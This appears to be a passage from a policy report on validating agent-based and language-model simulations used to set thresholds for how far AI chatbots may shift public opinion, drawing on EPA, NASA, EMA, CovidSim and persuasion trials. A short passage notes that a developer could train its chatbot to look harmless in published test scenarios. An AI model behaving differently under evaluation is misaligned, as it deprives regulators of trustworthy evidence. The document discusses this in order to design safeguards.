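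*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. It defines verification as proving a model true, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is known. Natural systems are open. A groundwater model, for example, needs the properties of rock at every point, and someone would have to dig up the whole site to know them perfectly.

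A successful prediction doesn't prove that a model is correct. If someone promises to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, a correct model would match the data, but a different model might match equally well, or two errors in the same model might cancel out. Matches can only make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied. Oreskes and colleagues called this confirmation, and stressed that it is always partial.

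They also had evidence that a model can match past data well and still predict poorly. In five studies, researchers checked groundwater models after the predicted period had passed and found that none had predicted it accurately. Modellers had fitted some of them to short records that missed much of the natural variation.

Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are most useful for guiding research and challenging assumptions. They argued that when public safety is at stake, the modeller must show how closely the model matches the world and where it stops matching. A society is at least as open a system as an aquifer, and voters can also react to a forecast.

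The ecologist Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, replied that validation doesn't have to establish truth. A model is valid if it meets stated performance requirements for its intended use, even if its mechanisms are wrong. The modeller must specify the purpose, criteria and context before the test. The philosopher Wendy Parker, in *Model Evaluation*, likewise argues for judging models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes.

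Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that calling a model adequate for showing compliance with a regulation doesn't establish that the regulation is adequate, and they asked who decides how much error is acceptable. For an AI influence threshold, this means that a simulation can't justify the 2-point limit on the population-wide shift, even if it meets its stated criteria.

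Rykiel's reply works well for uses that someone can test, and engineering standards depend on the same idea. But Rykiel accepted that modellers must revalidate a model when the context changes, and that they can't validate its theory. For a chatbot stronger than any yet observed, the regulator has only the theory, so the objection by Oreskes and colleagues still applies. That objection is a good reason for people other than the modellers to examine the theory.

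### A list of approved models

EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models* (2025), often called Appendix W after its place in the federal regulations, names the models EPA prefers for air pollution. Congress called for consistent modelling in 1977, and EPA published the first version of the guideline the following year. Anyone who follows the instructions for a preferred model can use it without first showing that it suits the site. If they alter it in a way that changes the predicted concentrations, they have to justify it as an alternative model.

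EPA requires a preferred model to meet six conditions, in addition to peer review and a performance evaluation. The right-hand column suggests equivalents for a list of accepted influence simulations:

| Condition for an air quality model | Equivalent for an influence simulation |
|---|---|
| Common programming language and type of computer | Runs on hardware that a regulator can rent |
| Documentation of the mathematics, data needs and operation | All rules, prompts and settings published |
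| Complete test dataset with inputs and results | A standard campaign, with the expected range for *k* over many runs |
| Useful to typical users, such as state air agencies | Staff at an electoral commission can run it without the developer's help |
| Robust comparison with measurements or established techniques | Comparison with trials in towns or staged releases |
| Source code available at reasonable cost; nothing proprietary | Also includes downloadable weights for any language model that plays the people |

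An applicant can get approval for an alternative model in three ways:

- Its results are within 2% of those from a preferred model.
- It performs better than a comparable preferred model against measurements for the same application.
- No preferred model exists. The alternative then needs peer review, a theoretical case that it applies, adequate data, an agreed protocol and tests showing that it isn't inappropriately biased.

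An EPA regional office makes the decision, with written agreement from a central Model Clearinghouse that keeps the regions consistent with one another. The third route excludes models that tend to underestimate pollution if the result will be used as an absolute number.

All influence simulations would have to start with the third route, and few could pass the test for bias until someone had measured *k* in a real society. Even after a regulator had approved one simulation, others would struggle to match its *k* within 2%. In the earlier example, each convert talks to two opponents, each of whom has a 40% chance of switching, so *k* is 5. A change of only 0.2 percentage points in the switching rate moves *k* by 2%, and estimating the rate that precisely would take about 230,000 replies from the language model. A regulator would need a wider tolerance, based on how much error is acceptable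 for the decision.

Work on chemical pollution offers a way to build a first list. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wanted a simple model of how long chemicals persist and how far they travel. Its experts set performance goals in 2001, before choosing a model. They then compared nine existing models and built a consensus model from the minimum set of key components. More than half of the effort went into concept and formulation. Teams that build influence simulations could run the same campaign through all their simulations to see which components change *k*. Agreement among the simulations would still be weak evidence of accuracy if they shared an assumption about how people change their minds.

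EPA also saves effort by starting with a simple, cautious model that assumes, for example, the worst weather. If that model predicts no violation, the applicant may not need a detailed one. The cautious threshold in the referendum example, based on the highest plausible *k*, could serve the same purpose. Chatbots below it would need no further study, and those above it would need either safeguards or more detailed study. This works only if the regulator has good evidence for the highest plausible *k*.

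EPA's official list of models changes slowly because the agency must go through formal rulemaking, with public comment, to amend Appendix W. The National Research Council warned that such procedures can discourage EPA from improving a model, though some affected parties like the stability. Because AI developers release new systems every few months, a regulator could write the tests into the rule and let a technical body update the list of simulations that pass.

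### Public comment and the courts

When EPA proposes a rule, it has to publish the supporting documents and invite comments. Members of the public sometimes know things experts have missed, such as a way people come into contact with a pollutant, but few can examine a computer model as thoroughly as a company with its own scientists. Communities near some hazardous waste sites can get federal grants to hire technical experts. Voters' groups would need similar help to challenge an influence simulation.

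People who object to a rule can also sue. If the model behind it has been through public comment, US courts generally defer to EPA's technical judgement. In *National Oilseed Processors Association v. Browner* (1996), a federal district court upheld EPA after asking only whether the agency had the "sufficient evidence" that the law required, without independently reviewing its scientific judgements. An appeals court later reversed part of the decision on other grounds.

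In *State of Ohio v. EPA* (1986), an appeals court sent back EPA's decision to allow a 400% increase in emissions from large power plants on the shore of Lake Erie. EPA had used CRSTER, a general model of how air pollution disperses, and the court found that EPA hadn't adequately shown the model could handle the local weather and geography. The court held that allowing the increase without evaluating or testing the model at the site was "arbitrary and capricious".

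A regulator that relied on the park trial to set a threshold for a national referendum, without testing or justifying the differences between the two, would be in a similar position. Courts have also sent models back to EPA when the agency received comments refuting a critical assumption and neither revised the model nor explained its decision.

In these disputes, judges considered whether EPA had evidence, had answered its critics and had used the model where it applied. They did not have to work out the correct prediction, so a model upheld in court may still be inaccurate.

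Lawsuits may also make thresholds laxer. According to the council, people usually sue only when they stand to gain something important, because cases are slow and expensive. An AI developer whose product falls just above the threshold has a reason to challenge it, but voters harmed by a lax threshold may never find out that a chatbot influenced them. The regulator could partly correct for this by paying an independent critic to argue that each proposed threshold is too lax.

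### ODD and TRACE

A critic needs to know what the modellers built and how they tested it. Agent-based modellers have developed two formats for documenting this. Volker Grimm and other ecologists introduced ODD ("Overview, Design concepts, Details") in 2006. An ODD description covers the model's purpose, the agents and their characteristics, the order of events, the ideas behind the design, the starting conditions, the input data and each part of the model, in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it.

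An ODD description of a rule-based simulation would include the switching rule. When a language model simulates the population, the description can give only the prompt, the model's version and the settings, so a reader would also need the same weights to rebuild the simulation.

TRACE records the evidence for a model. Its name is short for "transparent and comprehensive model evaludation", a blend of "evaluation" and "validation". The examples are illustrative:

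| TRACE element | What the team would record for the referendum simulation |
|---|---|
| Problem formulation | The regulator's question and how the answer will be used |
| Model description | The ODD document |
| Data evaluation | Where the friendship survey came from and how reliable it is |
| Conceptual model evaluation | Why the simulation includes friends but leaves out, say, religious leaders |
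| Implementation verification | Tests of the code, such as the circle of ten |
| Model output verification | How well results match known data, and how much tuning this took |
| Model analysis | Which settings change *k*, and why |
| Model output corroboration | Comparison with data that the team didn't use to build or tune the simulation |

Oreskes and colleagues described how modellers often keep adjusting a model after it fails its test, which turns the test data into tuning data. Keeping tuning separate from corroboration addresses this problem. TRACE recommends keeping a notebook throughout the work, which makes such adjustments harder to hide or forget.

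Neither ODD nor TRACE sets a minimum standard that a simulation must meet. A team can describe a poor simulation perfectly in ODD and admit in TRACE that it never compared the results with new data.

### When an AI developer builds the simulation

An AI developer might build the simulation, own the data on how people use its chatbot, and have to comply with the resulting threshold. Documentation alone can't resolve this conflict of interest, because the developer also decides what to document.

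NASA grades technical review by its formality and independence. On the 2008 scale, an informal internal review scored 1, a formal internal review 2, an external review 3, and an external review with an independent evaluation 4. The current standard requires outsiders to reproduce the findings for a 4. In the James Webb telescope example, a review by another NASA centre would have counted as external. That makes sense within a government agency, but divisions of an AI company have the same shareholders, so one division's review of another's work should count as internal.

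EPA's test for reviewers is more useful here. The result of a review shouldn't directly and predictably affect a reviewer's finances, and any rare exception needs public justification. The test would exclude the developer's employees and shareholders, and probably those of its competitors, who might benefit from a threshold that keeps the developer's chatbot off the market.

EPA treats bias separately from conflicts of interest. Experts inevitably have views, so EPA tries to balance those views across a panel. A panel on an influence simulation could include a researcher who thinks political messages rarely change votes and one who thinks their effects are large.

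Reviewers also need money and time. The National Research Council thought it unreasonable to expect unpaid reviewers to inspect a complex model's code and run it on a range of problems, and considered paying reviewers part of the cost of using the model. For influence simulations, the regulator could fund reviews by charging all developers a fee and choose the reviewers itself, so that reviewers don't depend on the company under review for future contracts.

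EPA's handling of air pollution shows that developers can have a role in the process. Companies can run the models for their own permit applications, but EPA specifies the preferred model and its settings, and anyone can inspect the code. An AI developer could likewise run an approved simulation that someone else maintains. The developer would still supply the estimate of its chatbot's effect on individuals, so the regulator should repeat some of the trials behind that estimate or pay an independent laboratory to do so.

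The regulator also needs to see every run. Suppose *k* varies evenly between 1 and 4 across equally reasonable wordings of the prompts. The average *k* is 2.5, which gives a threshold of 0.8 points for a limit of 2. If a developer tries 20 wordings and reports only the lowest *k*, it will typically get about 1.14, which gives a threshold of 1.75. No run would be falsified, and reviewers who reproduced the reported run would get the same result. To prevent this, the developer should register its planned runs in advance and submit all the results, including those from runs it abandoned.

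*Model Selection and Use*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2007 report, recommends putting the data, software and exact commands on a public website when the stakes are high, unless the data are private, proprietary or too large. The National Academies doubted that opponents would use the material to raise endless minor objections, as some people fear, because a regulator can invite critics to run the analysis themselves and see whether their objections change the result.

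Chatbot conversations about politics are private, so reviewers may have to examine them in a secure facility while the public sees only summaries. Influence simulations also carry risks that air quality models don't. A political campaign could use an accurate simulation to rehearse manipulation, and a developer could train its chatbot to look harmless in the published scenarios.

The regulator could publish the code and documentation but keep some test campaigns secret and change them regularly. This would make it harder for the developer to train its model to pass the tests, but it would not stop a campaign from rehearsing on the published simulation. If a simulation became accurate enough to help manipulators, the regulator might have to restrict the full version to approved reviewers. Those reviewers would have to include independent critics of both the developer and the regulator, with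 the right to publish their conclusions.

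## How standards and scrutiny have worked on two agent-based models

Two agent-based models have been through this kind of scrutiny. One simulates the immune system fighting tuberculosis, and its developers planned an assessment under V&V 40 before anyone relied on the model. The other, CovidSim, simulates an epidemic and helped to change UK policy in March 2020. Most of the public scrutiny of CovidSim came afterwards.

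### A simulated immune system

The Universal Immune System Simulator represents cells, bacteria and molecules as agents that move around a small two-dimensional patch of tissue and interact according to fixed rules. The tuberculosis version takes 22 measurements describing a patient, such as age and the number of bacteria in the sputum. It predicts how the patient will respond to a therapeutic vaccine, which doctors give alongside antibiotics to shorten treatment.

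Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues (2022), in *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model*, ask which dose of a new vaccine provokes the strongest immune response in tuberculosis patients, which isn't always the highest dose. In their context of use, the simulation covers many more patients than a trial could enrol and supports the choice of dose, but the final choice rests on clinical studies. They therefore rate model influence as low. They rate decision consequence as medium because a slightly wrong dose would make treatment less effective, while a confirmatory trial would catch a grossly wrong one. Together, these ratings give a medium-low model risk.

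The developers had previously proposed a more ambitious use. *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* (Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that would significantly reduce the number of people in the dose trial. It rates that version's regulatory impact, meaning how far modelling replaces the usual evidence, as medium. The 2022 plan rates the impact as low because the simulation now only supports the trial.

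The long-term aim is still to reduce human trials, and Curreli and colleagues promise more extensive validation before they propose using the model for that. A regulator should require the same of a social simulation that starts as minor supporting evidence, because people may later treat its record in that role as a reason to rely on it alone.

### Verification tests for agent-based models

Engineers often verify a program by comparing its output with the exact solution of an equation. An agent-based model usually has no such equation, so the developers devised other tests. The pass marks below are theirs, and the last column adapts the tests to the referendum simulation:

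| Test | Pass mark for the immune simulator | Referendum simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same inputs and random seed give the same output | Two runs with the same seed give the same *k* |
| Time step | Error below 5% compared with the shortest practical step | Daily and hourly conversations give similar results |
| Smoothness | None; a higher score means a greater risk of numerical faults | Support doesn't jump because of a coding error |
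| Parameter sweep | Outputs stay biologically plausible and vary no more than in clinical studies, or about 70% of the mean | No combination of settings gives support above 100% |
| Consistency | Over 1,000 runs with different seeds, a bell curve and a similar curve with heavier tails fit the results about equally well | The same, for *k* |
| Sample size | 600 runs, limited by computing time | Enough runs to give a stable average |

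For the time-step test, suppose the referendum simulation produces a shift of 2 points with hourly steps and 1.8 points with daily steps. The error is (2 − 1.8)/2, or 10%, so the daily version fails the test.

The smoothness test takes each point in a series with its three neighbours on either side, and divides the standard deviation of the step-to-step changes by the absolute value of their average. In a simulated infection, a high score suggests a fault. In a society, however, opinion can shift suddenly, as in the chain of 100 people who each wait for one more supporter. A modeller who smoothed out every jump might remove the effect the regulator most needs to know about.

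The consistency test has a similar weakness. If opinion tips in half the runs but not in the other half, the results form two clusters. Both curves fit these results about equally badly, so the simulation could pass. The immune simulator's developers also inspect the histogram by eye, which would reveal the clusters.

*Model verification tools* (Russo, Parasiliti Palumbo and colleagues, 2022) presents free software for the first four tests. One of the software's methods for the parameter sweep ranks the inputs and outputs and measures how strongly they are correlated. This works only if the output keeps rising or keeps falling as an input rises. If a chatbot's effect grows with use until people become suspicious, then shrinks back to nothing, the correlation could be close to zero even though use matters a great deal.

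The software also offers Sobol analysis, which divides the variation in the output among the inputs and doesn't have this problem. It requires *N*(2*D* + 2) runs for *D* inputs and *N* base samples. With 22 inputs and 1,000 samples, that is 46,000 runs. The immune simulator takes about a minute per patient on a desktop computer, so the analysis would take about 32 days on one machine. A simulated population would take far longer if every agent called a language model.

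### Validation against one small trial

The main comparator is a South African trial of the RUTI vaccine, in which 96 people received a placebo or a dose of 5, 25 or 50 micrograms. The developers planned to simulate 100 patients at each of the three doses and compare their levels of interferon gamma, a molecule that signals an immune response, with those of the trial participants on three days. They would use only the HIV-negative participants, 12 per group.

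Twelve people per group are too few to identify the best dose reliably. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 70% of the mean, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 56% of the mean. A simulation that chose one of the three doses at random would also match the trial's result a third of the time. Simulating more patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of real patients.

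The participants also had latent rather than active tuberculosis, while the simulation is meant to help choose a dose for patients with tuberculosis of the lungs. The trial supplied only two of the 22 inputs, age and weight, and the developers took the rest from published distributions. They disclosed most of these limits. They set low goals for both the comparator and the comparison, and acknowledged that one trial of one vaccine only partly covers the intended use.

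The plan is weakest on how closely the simulation has to match measured data. It gives numerical pass marks for the parameter sweep and for consistency across random seeds, but no maximum difference between simulated and measured interferon gamma. It does allow the output to change by at most 10% when the developers vary each of six key inputs, including age and bacterial load, but a simulation that wrongly ignored all six would pass this test. For an influence simulation, a regulator should put at least as much effort into the pass mark for *k* as the developers here put into the code.

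The plan also includes broader checks, such as whether the simulation reproduces the death rate of untreated patients and the share of latent infections that become active. These are useful tests of the disease model, but they don't show which vaccine dose is best. Similarly, a social simulation might reproduce normal turnout and party loyalty but be wrong about how chatbots influence voters.

### What the European Medicines Agency decided

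In September 2022 Mimesis, a University of Catania spin-off, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for advice on the simulator. According to In Silico World, the EU-funded project behind the request, Mimesis asked whether the context of use was clear, the risk assessment sound and the credibility plan adequate, and whether qualitative comparisons could count as evidence.

VPH Institute's *A new era for tuberculosis vaccines is coming* (2024) reported that EMA had given positive advice and a letter of support, while stressing the need for more data. EMA offers such letters when a method looks promising but can't yet be qualified, meaning formally accepted for a stated use. The advice is normally confidential, but In Silico World published the documents from its dealings with EMA so that others could learn from them. Regulators of AI influence thresholds should publish such advice themselves,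 at least in summary, so that later applicants and critics don't have to rely on the original applicant to release it.

The project's other application, for a simulation that estimates a patient's risk of hip fracture from a CT scan, went worse. The developers first wanted to use it in late-stage trials of osteoporosis drugs, then narrowed the proposal to earlier trials that only compare doses. They proposed to validate it on about 100 patients, four of whom had broken a hip. EMA still required a full-scale clinical trial.

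*Regulatory perspective on qualification of Modelling and Simulation based methods*, a set of slides by the regulator Musuamba Tshinanu, evidently describes the same case with the name removed. The applicant replied that nobody was likely to pay for so large a study just to improve dose selection, and EMA's committee found the proposal unacceptable. Narrowing the context of use reduces the evidence required, but also the reward for collecting it. An AI developer might similarly decide that a trial in 144 towns costs more than the simulation is worth, and the regulator would then have to fund the trial or do without the simulation.

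Disputes over the context of use are normal. *Identifying and overcoming challenges in the EMA's qualification of novel methodologies* (2024) examined 43 procedures from 2021 and 2022 and found that EMA's committee required changes to the proposed context of use in nearly 90% of them, and that nearly half had problems with the validation strategy.

Full qualification is rare for models of this kind. By October 2025, EMA had qualified only one mechanistic modelling platform, Simcyp, for predicting drug interactions (EMA 2026). The qualification took two and a half years and applies to version 19 of the software, so users of later versions need further evidence. At that pace, a language model used to simulate voters could be obsolete before the simulation was approved.

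Workshop participants noted that regulators can also accept a new model for a particular drug without qualification, under ICH M15, which covers agent-based models. EMA is planning guidance on mechanistic models too, and VPH Institute's *VPH commends EMA's Mechanistic Modelling Guideline Initiative urging broader scope* reports a request to include agent-based models explicitly. The tuberculosis simulator is now getting a better test than the South African trial provided. Its developers are comparing its predictions with a newer RUTI trial as that trial runs, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database.

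### CovidSim in March 2020

CovidSim simulates individuals who catch and pass on a virus at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London adapted it from a simulation of pandemic influenza. On 16 March 2020 the team published its results as *Report 9*, which compared two strategies. Mitigation would slow the epidemic and protect the most vulnerable, while suppression would cut contact between people enough to make cases fall.

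The report predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything. The best mitigation policy would roughly halve that number, but patients would still need at least eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide. The team therefore recommended suppression. The government asked people to avoid non-essential contact the same day and announced a lockdown a week later.

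Ministers also had advice from other modelling groups and early data from Italian and British hospitals, so CovidSim's influence was less than "controlling" on NASA's grid. But a wrong decision would have been catastrophic, and the grid marks catastrophic consequences red whenever the model's influence is moderate or higher.

Some of the report's results depended on the simulation much more than others. The report assumed that the virus would kill 0.9% of those infected and found that an unchecked epidemic would infect 81% of the population. For 65 million people, this gives about 474,000 deaths, close to the headline figure. Anyone could check that with a calculator, but predicting the effect of closing schools or isolating households required the simulation.

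An influence simulation may have no equivalent of this simple calculation, because everything that *k* adds depends on how the simulated people interact.

### The code and its uncertainty

Ferguson wrote on Twitter that the program was thousands of lines of undocumented code, written for influenza more than 13 years earlier. After the team released a tidied version in the spring, software engineers criticised its structure and lack of tests. They also complained that it could give different results from the same random seed, a fault that the immune simulator's repeatability test is meant to catch. The program's defenders replied that users should average many runs anyway. Averaging deals with random variation, but it doesn't show that the unexplained differences are random.

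Stephen Eglen, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the report's analysis with the released code in mid-2020. Most of his numbers were within 5% of the published ones. This showed that other people could reproduce the results, which had been doubted, but it couldn't show that the results were right.

Researchers at Edinburgh, led by Ken Rice, then compared CovidSim with what had happened. They concluded in the BMJ in October 2020 that it would have forecast the epidemic well if the CovidSim team had assumed that each infected person initially infects about 3.5 others. *Report 9* had used 2.4 and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. With no change in behaviour or immunity, one case leads to about 80 new cases in the fifth round of infection at 2.4 and about 525 at 3.5. The main error was therefore in an input, and the CovidSim team's sensitivity test missed it because its range was too narrow.

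Wouter Edeling and colleagues examined the inputs more thoroughly in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021). They found that the output was highly sensitive to only 19 of the program's 940 parameters, and that the simulation could amplify uncertainty in its inputs about threefold. Inputs uncertain by 10% could therefore make the predicted deaths uncertain by about 30%.

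This exposes a problem with NASA's suggested percentages for robustness. The 19 parameters are 2% of the total, so a team that tested only those would have covered "few" inputs, while one that tested 500 others would have covered "most" and learned very little. In its definitions, NASA also asks teams to test the most sensitive inputs, and an assessor should give that condition more weight than the number of inputs tested.

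### How CovidSim might have scored

These grades are a retrospective judgement based on NASA's definitions. The last column repeats the illustrative requirements for a red cell:

| Factor | Position in March 2020 | Likely grade | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Old, largely undocumented code | 0 or 1 | 3 |
| Validation | Earlier work on influenza, but no comparison with a full covid epidemic | 1 | 3 |
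| Uncertainty | Several scenarios, but no overall range for deaths | 1 | 3 |
| Technical review | Government advisers discussed the results, but outsiders couldn't run the code | 1 or 2 | 4 |

Other factors were stronger. The report gave sources for its main medical inputs, and the team had years of experience using the simulation for a similar disease.

CovidSim would have failed on these grades, but ministers couldn't sensibly have waited for it to pass. If infections double every four days, they grow elevenfold during a two-week review. The standards grade the evidence for a model, but a decision-maker also has to consider the cost of delay and what the other evidence supports. The simple calculation and the hospital data already made a strong case for acting quickly. They were much less useful for choosing between particular restrictions, so the model's weak grades mattered more for that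 choice.

### A defence contest to simulate human behaviour

Neither CovidSim nor the immune simulator is meant to predict what people will decide. DARPA's SocialSim, a US defence research programme, tested simulations of human social behaviour against real data. In one contest, teams received 30 months of records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and had to predict the activity that followed. *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem* (2019), by James Blythe and colleagues, describes one of the winning entries, which simulated about 3 million users taking 30 million actions.

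The contest scored accuracy on many measures, which is close to what NASA's validation factor covers. It was not a full credibility assessment, because it didn't start from a decision and work out how much accuracy that decision needed.

Blythe and colleagues tried six kinds of agent, and the most successful overall simply drew each user's next action from a fixed set of probabilities, which assumes that people keep their old habits. Such agents may predict an ordinary month very well, but their behavior doesn't respond to persuasion, so a simulation using them would show zero effect for any chatbot.

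### Which case is closer to an AI influence threshold?

CovidSim is the closer match to a simulation used to set AI influence thresholds. It informed a decision about a whole country, a mistake could have been catastrophic, and nobody could run a controlled trial of the alternatives. The tuberculosis simulator had low influence, and a later trial would catch its worst errors. A regulator with no other evidence about *k* would rely heavily on the simulation and have no later trial to catch its errors.

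The regulator usually has more time than ministers had in March 2020, though perhaps only months if a developer is about to release a new system. But more time doesn't guarantee better evidence. According to a review presented at EMA's workshop, 65% of the agency's procedures involving mechanistic models addressed uncertainty only briefly.

Both cases are also easier than an influence threshold because neither model had to predict how people react. Immune cells don't change their response to the vaccine because of news about it. People do react to an epidemic, but CovidSim's users entered that reaction as an assumption, for example that half of households would comply with quarantine. An influence simulation mainly has to predict how people react to the chatbot, to one another and to news about manipulation.

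Mistakes in an epidemic model also show up quickly. Hospitals reported deaths every day, and within months researchers could tell that 2.4 had been too low. A referendum gives the regulator a single result with nothing to compare it to, so it could take several campaigns to gather enough data to find an error in *k*.

The regulator can at least avoid CovidSim's most preventable problem. The new virus left little time to estimate the model's inputs, but the code had existed for more than 13 years, which was more than enough time to document it, test it and let outsiders run it. Most of that work on an influence simulation doesn't depend on which chatbot comes next, so a regulator could require it now. Only the new system's trial results and a check of the tested range would be left for the weeks before a release.

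## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, with a worked assessment

In March 2020, ministers had to decide whether CovidSim was good enough to act on, whatever grades it deserved. Every model assessment ends with the same adequacy decision, a judgement on whether the evidence is enough for the context of use.

### How assessors reach the decision

The FDA asks medical device developers to judge twice whether their evidence is enough, first for the evidence they plan to gather and then for the evidence they obtained. A review of simulated heart valves, *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, notes that the early check can prevent wasted spending when validation data are expensive to collect.

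No formula turns the grades into a decision. Brent Craven, an FDA science adviser, said in an agency webinar that V&V 40 doesn't put a number on a model's final credibility, and that the decision often rests on a justification that is "somewhat subjective sometimes". A model that misses a goal can still pass if the developer can explain why the results are sufficient, and a model that meets every goal can fail if its prediction is too close to the threshold for harm. Under M15, the drug guideline that FDA issued in June, developers set technical criteria in advance, and a team from several disciplines then decides whether the model's results count as evidence.

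Some models do pass this kind of assessment. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* compares the level its model achieved on each V&V 40 factor with a target. It concludes that the model is credible for low- to medium-risk uses, provided that the tests and the model both run in one particular mode.

### An invented case

This case is invented, except for the published trial results. A chatbot argues for road pricing, which charges drivers by the mile, whenever a conversation gives it the chance. It reaches 20% of a country's adults, and no vote on road pricing is due. The regulator will tolerate a shift of up to 1 percentage point in public support. Any chatbot above the resulting threshold may discuss road pricing only when the user raises it.

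The regulator uses this formula:

> population shift = share of adults reached × average shift among those reached × multiplier for onward spread

The multiplier *m* is 1 if the people who are reached influence nobody else, and 2 if their conversations with others double the total shift. The amplification factor *k* is the share of people reached times *m*.

With 20% reached and a limit of 1 point, the threshold for the individual effect is 1/(0.2 × *m*), or 5 points divided by *m*. A trial measures the chatbot's effect on its users at 3 points:

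| Multiplier | Threshold for the individual effect | Population shift from this chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 0.6 points | Passes |
| 2 | 2.5 points | 1.2 points | Fails |
| 4 | 1.25 points | 2.4 points | Fails |

The chatbot passes if *m* is below 1.67 and fails if it is above. The share reached comes from the developer's records and the average shift comes from the trial, but *m* comes only from the simulation. The simulation's best estimate of *m* is 1.5, which gives a threshold of 3.3 points, so the chatbot passes at that estimate. However, the full range for *m* is 1 to 4, which includes values at which the chatbot fails.

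*Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* recommends showing that each part of a simulated trial is credible, as well as the whole. The same approach works here, because good evidence for two terms of the formula can't make up for poor evidence for the third.

### What a persuasion trial can supply

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot much like the invented one. They built their own chatbot service and let registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks:

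- In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- The control group used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third group also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

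With 20% of adults reached, the stealth result gives a population shift of 0.2 points before onward spread, so *m* would have to be 5 to reach the regulator's limit. The open-conversation result gives 4.2 points, far over the limit even without onward spread. But this assumes that every user has such a conversation. If only 1% of adults do, the shift is again about 0.2 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments, in which researchers pay people to have a persuasive conversation, probably overstate the danger. In ordinary use the chance to persuade seldom arises. The stealth chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. A regulator who multiplied the effect of an open conversation by the number of people who use a chatbot for any purpose would set a threshold much too strict.

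The trial may overstate how persuasive chatbots are, because few Americans have firm views on basic income, which should make them easier to persuade. It may also understate it, because the researchers kept the chatbot restrained and didn't train it to be more persuasive, which a determined company might do.

It was also too small to place a chatbot above or below any of the three thresholds in the table. With 2,566 people completing the final survey, the margin of error was 2.7 points, so a chatbot measured at 3 points might have a true effect anywhere from 0.3 to 5.7 points. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 18,000 people. In the invented case, the regulator paid for a trial of that size.

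The regulator also has to specify the threshold's unit, because a developer could pass a threshold of "5 points" on one measure and fail it on another. In Velez and colleagues' trial, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about 12% of the scale's range, and moved the hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points. Other trials, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), measure agreement from 0 to 100.

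The result also depends on when the effect is measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. If the invented chatbot's effect faded as quickly, its 3 points would fall to between 1.1 and 1.3. With a multiplier of 2, the chatbot would fail on the first day but pass a month later.

A limit on how much a chatbot changes people's opinions may not limit how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a persuasive conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated.

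Velez and colleagues surveyed the participants but not their friends, so their trial provides no value for *m*. *m* may also differ between kinds of persuasion. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in stealth conversations and 212 in open ones, which suggests that stealth users had less to repeat to others.

### Grading the case

If the regulator uses the best estimate of 1.5 and *m* is really 4, a chatbot just under the threshold will shift public opinion by 2.7 points. On the illustrative scale for harm to a society, this is a significant consequence, the fourth of five levels. The cell on NASA's grid then depends on what else the regulator knows about *m*:

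| Evidence about the multiplier | Model influence | Cell |
|---|---|---|
| The simulation alone | 5: Controlling | red |
| The simulation and ample data on similar systems | 4: Significant | red |
| The simulation, ample data on similar systems and a credible second simulation | 3: Moderate | yellow |

The modellers validated the simulation against discussion groups in which some members used an earlier chatbot, so the regulator shouldn't count those groups again as separate evidence. To reach level 4, the regulator needs other studies, such as surveys of how far opinions spread from users of earlier chatbots.

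Limited data from a small release of the chatbot itself would have the same effect on the grade as a second simulation, and the regulator would learn more from the data.

If a vote on road pricing were due, the consequence could be catastrophic, and the cell would be red in all three rows.

### Required and achieved levels

For a model with high-medium risk, *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* sets the goal at one of the top two options for every V&V 40 factor that has three or four options. In the invented case, the regulator adopted the illustrative levels for a red cell before seeing any results. The simulation is rule-based, so it does not use a language model to represent people.

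| Factor | Required | Achieved | Reason for the achieved level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 3 | 2 | Most settings have a formal source, but the speed at which suspicion spreads is the modellers' guess |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | A second programmer rebuilt the simulation from its written design and got the same results |
| Validation | 3 | 2 | It matches the discussion groups, but nobody has compared it with a real town |
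| Technical review, building | 4 | 3 | Outside experts approved the work but didn't reproduce the results |
| Process management, building | 2 | 2 | The team has approved roles and formal version control |
| Use assessment | 2 | 1 | Nobody has set a threshold with it before |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 2 | The inputs are documented, but the trial's margin of error of 1 point is too wide |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 3 | The team varied all the settings together under three different rules for how opinions spread |
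| Robustness | 3 | 3 | The team measured the effect of 16 of the 40 settings, including many of the most sensitive, and of some combinations |
| Technical review, use | 4 | 2 | Only the regulator's own staff formally reviewed the runs |
| Process management, use | 2 | 2 | As for building |

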